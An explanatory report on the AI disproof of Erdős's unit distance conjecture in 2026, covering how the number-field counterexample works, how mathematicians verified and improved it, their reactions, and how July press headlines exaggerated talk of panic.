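# How mathematicians and the press reacted to OpenAI's solution of an 80-year-old problem, July 2026

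## What was the 80-year-old problem, and how did the AI settle it?

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a question known as the unit distance problem. He guessed that the number grows only slightly faster than n. For 80 years nobody could prove or disprove this guess, called the unit distance conjecture. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI models had disproved it by describing arrangements of points with more unit-distance pairs than the conjecture allows.

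The press stories about panicking or unhappy mathematicians came in a wave in mid-July, two months after the solution. Kowal (2026), for example, reported the result on the Polish technology site chip.pl on 18 July, in *Sztuczna inteligencja rozwiązała problem matematyczny*. By then outside mathematicians had already checked, shortened and improved the proof.

### Nine points, then many

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explained the problem with two drawings of nine points. In a row, with each point one unit from the next, they make 8 pairs at distance one. In a three-by-three grid with the same spacing, they make 12, six across and six up and down. The maximum for nine points is 18. One arrangement that reaches it uses three copies of a triangle whose sides are all one unit long. Each copy is shifted from the others by one unit, so that the shifts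 form a second triangle, turned at an angle to the first. Each copy contains 3 pairs, which makes 9. Each corner of the original triangle also appears three times, and those three points are one unit from each other, which makes another 9.

Ágoston and Pálvölgyi (2020) list the general rule behind the trick in *Improved constant factor for the unit distance problem*. If u(n) is the largest possible number of unit pairs for n points, then u(ab) is at least a·u(b) + b·u(a). With a = b = 3 and u(3) = 3, u(9) is at least 18.

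Exact answers like this soon become too hard to find as n grows, so Erdős asked about the growth rate instead. A row of n points has n − 1 unit pairs, and an ordinary square grid has about 2n. Erdős saw that shrinking the grid can produce more, because some diagonal neighbours then also lie one unit apart. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains this with Pythagoras's theorem. Since 25 = 0² + 5² = 3² + 4², a grid with spacing 1/5 gives each point 12 neighbours at distance one instead of 4. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a spacing of 1/√65 gives 16. On a grid of 16 by 16 points, the plain spacing yields 480 unit pairs and the spacing 1/5 yields 976. The spacing 1/√65 yields only 912, because so many of the longer steps land outside the grid.

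That small loss at the edge limits the whole method. The best numbers to use are products of primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13, 17 and 29. Each new prime doubles the number of neighbours, from 8 for 5 to 16 for 65 and 32 for 1105. But the product also grows, faster and faster, and the steps soon become longer than the grid is wide. Erdős balanced the two effects and got about n^(1 + c/log log n) unit pairs, where c is a constant. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, because log log n goes to infinity, though very slowly (with natural logarithms it is about 5.4 when n is 10^100).

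Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that the number of unit pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. So for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.001, the count stays below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough. To disprove this, someone has to find a fixed exponent above 1 such that the count reaches n raised to that exponent for arbitrarily large n.

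Erdős also showed that the count never exceeds the order of n^(3/2). His proof used the fact that any two of the n points share at most two unit neighbours, since two circles of radius one cross in at most two points. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the upper bound to the order of n^(4/3). So the true exponent lay between 1 and 4/3, and nearly everyone expected it to be 1, with decent evidence. OpenAI's announcement (2026) cites work by Matoušek and by Alon, Bucić and Sauermann, who replaced ordinary distance with other ways of measuring distance in the plane and found that the conjecture holds for most of them. Erdős kept returning to the problem, offering $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and $500 by 1995.

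### How the counterexample works

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of OpenAI's proof. In this companion paper, nine outside mathematicians explained, simplified and commented on the proof. Their version starts with unit steps, which are displacements of length exactly one that lead from grid points to other grid points. In any grid-like set, the number of pairs of points exactly one apart is about half the number of unit steps times the number of points, minus some losses at the edge. Erdős's grid with spacing 1/5 has 12 unit steps. To disprove the conjecture, the number of unit steps has to grow like a fixed power of the number of points.

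Unit steps come from factoring primes in the complex numbers. The point (a, b) corresponds to the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. When a and b are whole numbers, these are the Gaussian integers, the number system behind Erdős's grid. The prime 5 factors in this system as (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing 2 + i by 2 − i gives (3 + 4i)/5, a step of length exactly one, 3/5 across and 4/5 up. In the same way, 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i) gives (5 + 12i)/13. Number theorists say that such primes split. Erdős's method keeps the number system and adds more and more primes that split in it.

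The model's proof keeps the set of primes fixed and enlarges the number system. Adding roots of a polynomial equation to the ordinary fractions gives a number field, and the field's degree is the number of fractions needed to write down one of its numbers. Fractions together with i have degree 2, since a + bi takes two. Adding √5 as well makes a typical number a + bi + c√5 + di√5, so the degree is 4. In a suitable field of degree 2f, the same prime can split into f mirror-image pairs of factors, compared with a single pair in the Gaussian integers. There is a separate choice of factor for each pair, and these choices multiply, so the number of possible unit steps grows exponentially with f.

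The whole numbers of a larger field do not form a grid in the plane, because they crowd together as densely as one likes. The proof gets around this with an old method from number theory. Both √5 and −√5 solve the equation x² = 5, and swapping one for the other can turn a small number into a large one. For example, √5 − 2 is about 0.24, while −√5 − 2 is about −4.24. The proof uses all f versions of each number as coordinates in a space of 2f dimensions, where the whole numbers of the field do form a well-spaced lattice. It then takes the part of this lattice where every coordinate stays below some bound R and drops all coordinates but one. This leaves a set of distinct points in the plane, which Scientific American calls a "shadow" of the higher-dimensional grid.

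A unit step must also keep its length of one in all f versions, or it would lead outside the region that the proof has defined. The proof meets this condition by using CM fields, which one can make by adding i to a field whose versions are all real. In a CM field, a number that has length one in a single version has length one in every version.

Suppose the region holds about C^f points and there are about u^f unit steps, with C and u fixed. The number of steps is then the number of points raised to the power log u / log C, which stays the same however large f becomes. In Erdős's grid, the number of steps doubles with every new prime, but each new prime is larger than the last and requires a greater increase in the number of points, so the number of steps grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of the number of points. With a fixed prime in a growing field, each doubling requires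 the same proportional increase in the number of points. If u is large enough to make up for the losses at the edge, there are at least n^(1+δ) unit pairs, for one fixed δ above zero and infinitely many n.

The argument could still fail in larger number systems, which often lack the Gaussian integers' unique factorization into primes. Once √−5 is available, for example, 6 is both 2 · 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Number theorists instead factor into ideals, collections of numbers that stand in for the missing factors, but many combinations of ideals correspond to no actual number. The proof handles this with the pigeonhole principle. It sorts the combinations into boxes, and the number of boxes is the field's class number, which measures how badly unique factorization fails. The fullest box must hold at least the average number of combinations, and dividing the combinations in that box by each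 other gives actual numbers, from which the unit steps follow as before. This works as long as the class number does not grow so fast that no steps are left. A quantity called the discriminant bounds the class number, so the proof needs fields whose degree grows without limit while the discriminant grows no faster than a constant raised to the power of the degree.

Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in the 1960s that such fields exist. They built towers of number fields, each containing the one below, and showed that some towers never end. If d basic symmetries generate all the symmetries of a tower, and at most d²/4 independent equations relate them, then the tower has infinitely many symmetries and so infinitely many fields. Alon and colleagues give an example that one can check by hand. They let only the primes 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 contribute to the discriminant, and they require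 101 to split completely in every field. Their tower has 5 basic symmetries and at most 6 equations, which is below the limit of 5²/4 = 6.25, so it is infinite.

None of these tools was new. The pigeonhole step resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for a different purpose, and Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already built infinite towers in which chosen primes split. In the companion paper, Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton and one of the nine, offers a technical reason why no number theorist had tried these tools on Erdős's problem. The natural way to generalize the grid is to pick one larger field and let the region grow, but this produces exactly Erdős's old bound, whichever field one picks. The natural first attempt therefore gives no hint that the field matters, or that a sequence of fields would help.

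### How much is gained

OpenAI's proof did not give a value for δ. The companion paper uses the tower above to get one, about 6.24 · 10^−38. It is this small because the simplified argument needs a grid finer by a factor of 101 raised to a power of about 1.5 quintillion, so C is enormous and u barely exceeds its threshold. For n^δ to reach 2, n would need about 5 · 10^36 digits. Any fixed δ above zero is still enough to refute Erdős.

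Sawin then tightened each step of the argument. *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (Sawin, 2026) proves that there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with at least a constant times n^1.014114 unit pairs. Part of the gain comes from letting the chosen primes split a little less than completely, which makes the Golod-Shafarevich criterion much easier to satisfy. Sawin also replaced the class number with a smaller quantity that serves the same purpose.

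An exponent of 1.014 makes little difference for any number of points that one could draw. For n = 10^100, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, n^0.014 is about 25. Leaving the constant aside, Sawin's theorem therefore gives about 25 unit pairs per point. Erdős's grid does far better at that size. With the product of the first 44 suitable primes, nearly every point of a grid of 10^100 points has about 70 trillion unit neighbours. Sawin's bound overtakes the grid only when n has roughly 10^21 digits. Its lead then grows without limit, which disproves the conjecture because the conjecture was about growth rates.

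This is also why nobody can show a picture of it. Understanding AI drew a small pattern made in a similar way, with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit pairs. A plain Erdős grid has more unit pairs, 7,632, with only 1,296 points.

### What the model did and what people did

The model was a general-purpose reasoning model, which works through long chains of steps. OpenAI has stressed that it did not train the model specially for mathematics or aim it at this problem. Its staff were trying the model on a collection of Erdős problems, the hundreds of open questions Erdős left behind, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) points out that the public could not use the model at the time of the announcement.

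According to Sawin, Lijie Chen of OpenAI used the model, and his colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the result. Scientific American reports that the team gave the model the conjecture about two weeks before the announcement and asked whether Erdős was right, and that the model produced hundreds of pages of reasoning and calculation in response. Alon and colleagues write that the model produced the mathematics in one shot, without people steering it. People then reworked the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The resulting paper has no human co-authors, and the blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted that it lists OpenAI as its author.

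So outside mathematicians read an edited text. OpenAI also abridged the model's reasoning before publishing it, and when Scientific American went to press, no outside expert had seen the raw output. Arul Shankar, a number theorist among the nine, found that in most of the reasoning he saw, the model was looking for a counterexample, quickly trying and dropping ideas from many areas until it found the right one. In one passage, the model considers that any best arrangement might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree, and that this could be a source of counterexamples and not just an annoyance. It then writes that "number fields deserve a closer look."

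After the first proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computing. According to Understanding AI's reading of the chart, the internal model succeeds about half the time with the most computing, which rules out a fluke on this problem. The announcement gives no figures for the rest of the collection, so the model's success rate on those problems is unknown. Other evidence suggests that several systems could have found the idea. Xiao Ma, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Michigan, got the publicly available GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture with a small hint. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), a September paper about a system in which many AI agents work together, describes a run with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and no internet access. After 15 rounds the system had a 22-page draft built on the same kind of towers. That run came after the announcement,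 when people already knew the conjecture was false. Alon and colleagues stress the value of knowing this, because most earlier effort had probably gone into proving the conjecture.

Before the announcement, Sellke and Sawhney asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check the proof because he knew the theory of Golod and Shafarevich, and he soon convinced himself that it was right. The mathematicians whom OpenAI had contacted then rewrote it. The model had used towers that grow by factors of three, and Victor Wang suggested factors of two, which are simpler to write down. The model had also made several primes split at once, which required carefully balancing how many primes split against how fast the discriminant grows. Sawin noticed that a single prime is enough. The rewritten proof takes a few pages and assumes algebraic number theory at the level of a first or second graduate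 course. People outside OpenAI also contributed an explicit exponent and an account of where the ideas had come from, but the model produced the counterexample itself.

A computer has also checked every new part of the proof. The check used Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a machine can verify each step. *Beyond the Library* (2026), a June paper on AI agents that translate research mathematics into Lean, contains a 14,831-line version of OpenAI's proof. It proves everything except two earlier results from the theory behind the towers, which the paper's authors compared by hand with the sources. A separate version by a system called Aleph Prover has about 33,000 lines and assumes the same two results.

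People using Lean still have to make sure that it is checking the right statement. The Lean website's entry for the problem, *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, specifies ordinary distance in the plane, because Lean's standard distance for pairs of numbers is the larger of the two coordinate differences. Under that distance the conjecture would be trivially false. If half the points were on a short vertical line and the other half on a parallel line one unit away, about n²/4 pairs would be at distance one.

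### After May: better exponents and an open question

Sawin's record was soon broken. On 21 May a contributor to the forum of Bloom's website raised the exponent to 1.0318 by using better sets of primes, found with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, in Sawin's argument. The public table *Erdős unit distance exponent* lists eight further entries from the next few days, some of which only swap two or three primes for others. A mathematician named Naslund posted the best of them, 1.0358, around 25 May, after combining his own changes to the proof with help from the same model. A contributor named Tseng supplied a lower exponent, about 1.0316, but this bound holds for all sufficiently large n, while the earlier results had been shown only for infinitely many n. The computer searches continued into June, as in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026).

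Sawin also showed that the method cannot raise the exponent beyond about 1.243, even with better primes and sharper estimates, so it cannot reach the 1984 upper bound of 4/3. Nobody has lowered that upper bound's exponent since. Lean's *Spencer-Szemerédi-Trotter unit-distance upper bound* records only improvements to the constant in front of n^(4/3). A conference paper, *Erdős's unit distance problem and rigidity* (2026), shows that proving a conjecture about rigid frameworks would lower the exponent. Its abstract still describes Erdős's grid as the conjectured optimum.

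Mathematicians have also used the construction on other problems. Before the end of May, Bloom, Sawin and two colleagues had disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, another of Erdős's ideas, which says that a set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products. *One Arithmetic Gadget, Two Problems* (2026) treats the two disproofs together. On 3 July, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, published his own explanation of the new arrangements, *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026). A November paper, *Power loss for the local Mizohata--Takeuchi estimate on smooth hypersurfaces* (2026), uses the same number fields in harmonic analysis, which studies waves and has no obvious connection with counting dots. Bloom had predicted in May that number theorists would now look at other problems in discrete geometry, but they have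 evidently gone beyond that field.

The unit distance problem is still unsolved. OpenAI's model showed that Erdős's answer was wrong but didn't find the right one, and the true growth rate lies somewhere between n^1.036 and n^1.333. No proof that settles it seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Clemen and Liu's September paper, *On the number of regular simplices in odd dimensions* (2026), cites an asymptotic solution of Erdős's question for four or more dimensions, but only "a recent breakthrough" for the plane.

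## What did the mathematicians who read the proof first say?

Each of the nine outside mathematicians wrote a signed section of the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, which came out with the announcement in May. Journalists were still drawing on these comments in July. Seven praised the proof outright, and the other two, Will Sawin and Victor Wang, wrote mainly about the mathematics. The nine differed much more over how hard the discovery had been and what would follow from it.

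### Verdicts on the proof

Noga Alon of Princeton had heard Erdős talk about the problem in lectures, and he believed everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. He called the solution "an outstanding achievement" and its use of number theory elegant. He wrote that, whatever the reasons for its success, the AI had done what many excellent researchers had tried and failed to do.

Newspapers most often quoted the verdict of Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist at Cambridge and the Collège de France. He said he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. Gowers also said at the outset that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. He was judging its importance, while others checked the proof.

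Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, had the relevant background and would have accepted the paper for any journal. He had once looked for a counterexample himself, and at the suggestion of a colleague, Boris Alexeev, he tried families of number fields whose degree stays bounded. He also thought of letting the degree grow, as the model did, but found the idea "very scary" because such arguments are hard to control and often fail. He warned against looking at a finished proof and declaring it obvious.

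Daniel Litt, also at Toronto, wrote that this was the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. Earlier ones had interested him only as signs of what might come. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, a *Nature* feature dated the day after the announcement, Castelvecchi (2026) described him as relatively unimpressed by AI's results so far and critical of the hype around them.

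Arul Shankar gave the model the most credit for originality. He called the proof "a clean execution of a very beautiful idea" and thought it showed that AI models can have ingenious ideas of their own and carry them through. He noted that fixing the primes and varying the number field is familiar in parts of number theory, but that using a tower of fields is much less common. Even so, he considered the proof very human.

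Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard found the argument beautiful, but believed the same experts could have found a counterexample themselves if they had met a month earlier to look for one and spent as much time on it as they later spent reading the model's proof. Nobody had called such a meeting because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. Her claim can't be tested now. Tsimerman's failed attempt is slight evidence against it, but he worked on the problem only briefly and without the other eight experts.

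Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, was less enthusiastic than the quotations from him suggest. He was very surprised at first, a little less so when he learned that the result was a counterexample, and less still when he saw that it generalized Erdős's own grid, though in a way he called highly non-trivial. He asked whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". In his view, it showed that number theory is far more relevant to such questions than anyone had suspected, but it brought no new geometric tools, which a proof of the conjecture would probably have required. He also insisted that people had significantly improved the model's proof and still had a vital part in understanding it and exploring its consequences.

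Sawin's section supports Bloom's caution about how widely the idea applies. He found serious obstacles to using the construction on two related problems: the smallest number of different distances that n points can have, and the unit distance problem in three dimensions. A prime factor of size N that doubles the number of unit steps would reduce the number of different distances only by a factor of about 1 + 1/N, which is too little to offset the loss from using a larger number field.

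Wang said the checking had gone smoothly because the final argument was so short. He suspected that people would have been less willing to check a longer one in detail.

### Forecasts about the field

Some of the nine said almost nothing about the future of AI, and Wang declined to comment on where it was heading. Alon, who had only briefly tried ChatGPT, wrote that AI's full potential impact on research was hard to overestimate. Tsimerman thought that AI systems might have an edge because they can persist in difficult territory without getting overwhelmed, but added that this was "not yet robustly true".

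Litt wanted to know how many more problems like this one there are. He compared it with the finite field Kakeya conjecture and the sensitivity conjecture, two other well-known problems that Zeev Dvir and Hao Huang, respectively, solved with short, clever arguments. Such cases have been rare, but he suspected mathematicians would soon find quite a few more. Such problems may remain unsolved because everyone working on them shares a wrong belief, or because the solution needs ideas from a field they don't know. He wrote that either explanation should make mathematicians somewhat uncomfortable, since it means specialization has made them miss good work. In his own area, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, many people work on long programmes of theory instead of single problems. AI had had minimal effect there so far, but he did not expect that to last.

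Gowers, who wrote the longest forecast, at first misunderstood the result. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told him about it on a video call, and Gowers thought Bubeck was saying that the model had proved the conjecture. He spent the evening wondering whether it might soon be "all over for mathematicians". He was very relieved when an email the next morning made clear that the model had disproved it. A proof seemed to him to require a major new idea, but he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He added that he did not know whether this had happened.

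Gowers then tried to work out whether the relief was justified. He and colleagues at Cambridge had been discussing a way to measure the difficulty of a proof by the length, in bits, of the shortest string of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. Since the expert could also try all 2^k possible strings of k bits, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, where t is the time needed to reconstruct the proof from the hints. Surprising hints have to count for more. "Look for a counterexample" is nominally one bit, because the alternative is to look for a proof, but an expert who gives the conjecture a one-in-sixteen chance of being false learns four bits from it. Gowers had thought a little about the problem and had never considered trying to disprove it.

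After that, an expert might need a nudge to generalize Erdős's grid. Sawin suggested a further hint, to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers guessed the complete list of hints would still be fairly short. He thought Larry Guth and Nets Katz's work on the number of different distances, which brought unexpected tools into combinatorial geometry, would have needed quite a bit more help. If so, AI might have an advantage in certain styles of problem without being about to overtake mathematicians in general. He called all this wild speculation, though Xiao Ma's success with GPT-5.5 and a small hint fits it rather well.

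Gowers did not expect the comfort to last, however. He guessed that progress would continue and that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could explain away as easier than they had looked. He thought that even if progress stalled, people would probably find it very difficult to compete with AI at solving problems. He added in a footnote that AI would soon reach a high level at building theories and asking interesting questions too.

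### Why Bloom's word counted

Seven months earlier, Bloom had publicly corrected OpenAI about the same collection of problems. In October 2025, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at the company, posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then went further and announced that the model had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, all of them open for decades.

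The model had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Bloom explained that "open" on his website meant only that he personally did not know of a solution, and he called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. The researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake. Terence Tao considered finding forgotten papers the most immediate benefit of AI for mathematicians. The mistake also reached the business press, where Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, treated it as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting less clear.

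So the obvious thing to check in May was whether someone had already solved the problem. Bloom knew its history as well as anyone, and his site listed 14 places where Erdős had discussed it. OpenAI also had Bloom and the others read the proof before announcing it, whereas in October he had responded to a claim that was already public. Sellke, whose post had started the October affair, was one of the two people at OpenAI who asked Litt to check the new proof.

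Bloom had also considered the problem hard before OpenAI announced its proof. On 16 April he included it in a blog post about his ten favourite Erdős problems, as the only one from discrete geometry. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* quotes him as saying that some mathematicians had grown dismissive of Erdős problems after AI solved several easy ones. He wanted to show that others had resisted serious work for decades. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the problems on his list eventually, but not within a month.

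Álvaro Figueira, a researcher at the Portuguese institute INESC TEC, said his first reaction to the headline was fatigue. In the institute's *Does Artificial Intelligence finally understand mathematics?*, he explained that the nine names changed his mind about how serious the result was, because mathematicians build their credibility over a lifetime and can lose it in a single announcement.

### The case for doubt

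Figueira called the result "a genuine milestone, but a modest one disguised as a revolution". He also thought that enthusiasm is rarely innocent when a company is preparing to sell shares to the public, as OpenAI was. The company had picked the commentators, the date and the quotations. In the main text of its announcement, OpenAI quoted Bloom's "moderated yes" and his closing passage about AI helping people explore "the cathedral of mathematics", but left out two paragraphs that came between them. One was about how some in the field might be disappointed, and the other was about how much people had improved the proof.

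Readers could find both in the companion paper, which OpenAI linked to. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had solicited the comments but that the mathematicians wrote them without the company's direct involvement. The comments themselves support this, because a company in full control of the text would probably have cut two of the passages. In one, Wood complained that the model's paper left out closely related earlier work. In the other, Wang asked whether mathematicians who post their papers freely had ever agreed to AI companies using them.

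A better reason for caution is that OpenAI chose which result to announce. The day after the announcement, the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, called the result clearly impressive but objected that "we have a numerator but not a denominator". Nobody outside OpenAI knew how many other problems the company had tried or how often the model had failed on them. Wood made much the same point in the companion paper, noting that one success leaves out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* quotes Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian of computing at Leiden University, who objected that the company had also kept its methods, training data and computing costs secret.

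Some of the doubts went too far. Marcus repeated the computer scientist Cal Newport's account that mathematicians had spotted the counterexample in a long transcript and extracted a proof from it. But according to the companion paper, the model produced the whole proof itself. Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist, compared the two versions in *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he co-writes, and sided with the companion paper. Some of his readers suspected that OpenAI had steered the model towards a counterexample. Another reader replied that the company's paper includes the prompt, which asks the model to settle the conjecture either way. Without the raw output, outsiders still had to rely partly on OpenAI's word about this.

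Another argument is that the result is correct but shows less about AI than it might seem to. Understanding AI made this argument at length a week after the announcement, saying that the problem happened to suit a machine. The solution combined two fields that few people know equally well, but a model's training data includes most of the mathematical literature in both. Finding it also meant working through an approach that looked unlikely to succeed, which a model can do much faster than the months a person would need. And since the answer was a counterexample, existing tools were enough.

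Bloom made the same argument in his comment by listing four conditions. A person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, believe in generalizing the grid to other number fields, and know enough about infinite towers of fields to finish the proof. Each condition was unlikely, and the model met all four. OpenAI hardly disputed the point about tools. Bubeck told Scientific American that the model had invented nothing fundamentally new and had "just executed like an amazing mathematician".

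How much this detracts from the achievement depends on what one expects of mathematicians, who also spend much of their time combining known ideas. A column from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA) attributed the success to known approaches, effort and a willingness to assume that Erdős was wrong. It added that a graduate student who had done the same would now be a celebrity.

The argument has a mixed record as a prediction. Gasarch thought the known tools and the counterexample might have made "a perfect storm" that would not recur for a while. Litt told Scientific American that the model had been lucky to find a case that experts had missed, but guessed that such cases would turn out not to be rare. Litt's guess was closer, since by 1 August, according to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI was announcing ten more mathematical advances by a newer model, including solutions to three Erdős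 problems. The part of the argument about counterexamples held up for longer. *OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a comment from August in which Gowers was still trying to explain why the most notable results by language models tended to be examples or counterexamples.

### Harris's complaint

The mathematician Michael Harris did not dispute the proof, but he objected to what the nine prominent mathematicians had left out and thought they had wasted the world's attention. In *About that Erdős problem*, a post in his newsletter Silicon Reckoner, he described what else was happening the week the proof appeared. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, and new Nasdaq rules meant that pension savings would soon be invested in their shares automatically. Students were booing speakers who praised AI at graduation ceremonies, and the US government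 had just put off AI regulation again.

Harris credited Wang with coming closest to addressing the public backlash, by asking about the "social contract" between mathematicians and AI companies. Otherwise he found only Wood's warning against hasty conclusions, which was unrelated to the backlash, and Gowers's parenthetical remark that solving many problems this way might be expensive and bad for the environment. Harris himself wanted to discuss who owns AI and who profits from it, given that the companies built it on everyone's work.

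A common answer to distrust of OpenAI is that a proof can be checked regardless of who announces it or why. This is a strong answer to doubts about whether the proof correctly disproves the conjecture. Gasarch noted that the final proof was readable, contrary to what many had feared of AI proofs, and *Beyond the Library* followed with a Lean check in June.

But Harris had accepted the proof, so this doesn't answer him. His description of the comments is accurate. In the nine's defence, they were writing about a mathematical argument, and Wang openly declined to go further. Harris also hoped that colleagues would join the public debate, and some soon did with the Leiden Declaration of 2 June, which criticized the commercial and military uses of models trained on mathematicians' papers.

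### Was anyone panicking?

In the companion paper, the nine mathematicians expected large changes, and several were uneasy about them, but none wrote that they feared for their own job. Gowers came closest to panic, during an evening he spent worrying about a proof that did not exist. Litt was uncomfortable with the way mathematicians specialize. Wood wrote that the community "urgently" needed to plan how to keep its work correct, properly credited and understood by people. Bloom ended by asking what other wonders were waiting.

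Journalists used stronger language from the start. Smithsonian magazine quotes a Wall Street Journal writer who said everyone in mathematics had "lost their minds" over the announcement. By 14 June The Washington Post (2026) described mathematicians as arguing for "the soul of their profession".

At least one of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, sounded more worried by the end of July. In May he had gone no further than saying that the proof "may be a foreshadowing event". When he won the Fields Medal in July, Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reported that he worried the field was in jeopardy. He was also leaving the University of Toronto for OpenAI and, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*, called AI safety the most important issue of our time.

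## What did chip.pl and other outlets report in July 2026?

Chip.pl published Kowal's short article on the evening of Saturday 18 July. According to its headline, AI has solved a problem that scientists struggled with for 80 years, and the scientists are now panicking ("ostro panikują", a colloquial phrase meaning roughly "seriously panicking"), but the article doesn't describe anyone panicking.

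### Inside the chip.pl article

Kowal writes that such an event would have seemed unreal to him a few years ago. He says many mathematicians now wonder how their discipline will change and whether the change is desirable, and some of them fear that people will stop playing the main role in discovering theorems. He lists other questions he says are under discussion: who the author is if a machine produced the proof and scientists only verified it, how future mathematicians should learn their trade, and whether researchers will end up designing AI systems more than solving problems themselves. He can understand, he writes, why not everyone is enthusiastic.

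"Fear" is the strongest word in the text, but the Polish verb, "obawiać się", is also commonly used to mean "be concerned". Kowal attributes the fear to "some mathematicians" without naming or quoting any.

Kowal names two people, and neither sounds alarmed in his account. Noga Alon, who wrote the companion paper with eight others, thinks that AI is already changing how mathematicians do research and that this solution is the most spectacular example so far. Kowal introduces the other, Thomas Chen of the University of Texas at Austin, as one of the "more balanced" voices. Chen expects AI to become a very valuable research tool, though mathematicians still have to work out where it belongs. He wants it to help them find new ideas and directions, not replace them, and he compares AI to computers, which transformed calculation.

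So "panic" misreports what people in the article said. The headline also enlarges the group, from some worried mathematicians to the scientists who struggled with the problem. Alon belongs to that larger group as much as anyone, and in May he had called the solution an outstanding achievement. Kowal may not be to blame, since editors often write the headlines.

The worries are real, though Kowal doesn't say who has them. Six weeks earlier, Hulick (2026) had reported in the Science News article *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails* that the result was correct but challenged the norms of mathematics on checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open to everyone. Kowal's question about authorship is the same as Hulick's point about credit.

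Kowal's sources are less clear. The only one he states is OpenAI, in a last line that links to the company's proof. He doesn't name OpenAI anywhere else. The text says "a certain team" announced the result in May, so a reader who stops before the last line never learns that the news came from a company with a commercial interest. The proof can't be the source for the two mathematicians' views, because it is a mathematical paper from May. Chen was also not among the nine people OpenAI had asked to comment.

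The proof did not cause the panic. The French site Techno-Science.net had already cited the same document on 12 June, under the calm headline *Une IA d'OpenAI résout une énigme mathématique vieille de 80 ans* (2026), which means "An OpenAI AI solves an 80-year-old mathematical puzzle".

### Unhappy in Belgrade, worried in Sarajevo

The Serbian site Telegraf ran the story on the morning of 17 July, a day before chip.pl, in a section for curiosities and miscellany. The headline of *Veštačka inteligencija rešila NAUČNU ENIGMU staru 80 godina* (Kranjčević, 2026) ends with the claim that mathematicians "are not happy". Being unhappy is much milder than panicking, and the phrase fits some people, such as Michael Harris, who was angry about the companies behind such results. But it is misleading about mathematicians in general, because most of those who had read the proof closely were delighted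 with it.

The Sarajevo newspaper Oslobođenje published its version, *Zagonetka stara osam desetljeća riješena, ali matematičari upozoravaju na opasnost AI-ja* (2026), on 18 July, some hours before chip.pl. In the headline, the newspaper says that mathematicians are warning of the danger of AI. Unlike Kowal, it supports this claim with named people, again Alon and Chen.

Alon says much the same as in the Polish article, but he also says that AI models sometimes produce completely wrong or nonsensical results, so people have to check their solutions carefully. Chen's comments are very different from those in the Polish article. He warns against relying on systems whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and says this touches the very foundation of what mathematics should be as a human endeavour. He adds that on harder problems, AI still often gives answers that people can't rely on without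 further analysis and their own mathematical intuition.

| | Kowal, chip.pl | Oslobođenje |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Scientists are "seriously panicking" | Mathematicians warn of the danger of AI |
| Alon's view | AI is changing research, and this is the most spectacular example | The same, but AI sometimes produces nonsense and needs checking |
| Chen's view | AI can be a valuable tool and should help mathematicians, not replace them | Black boxes threaten the foundation of mathematics, and hard problems still need human intuition |
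| Worries | Losing the main role in discovery, authorship, training, designing AI instead of solving problems | Black boxes, errors, uncritical reliance on AI |
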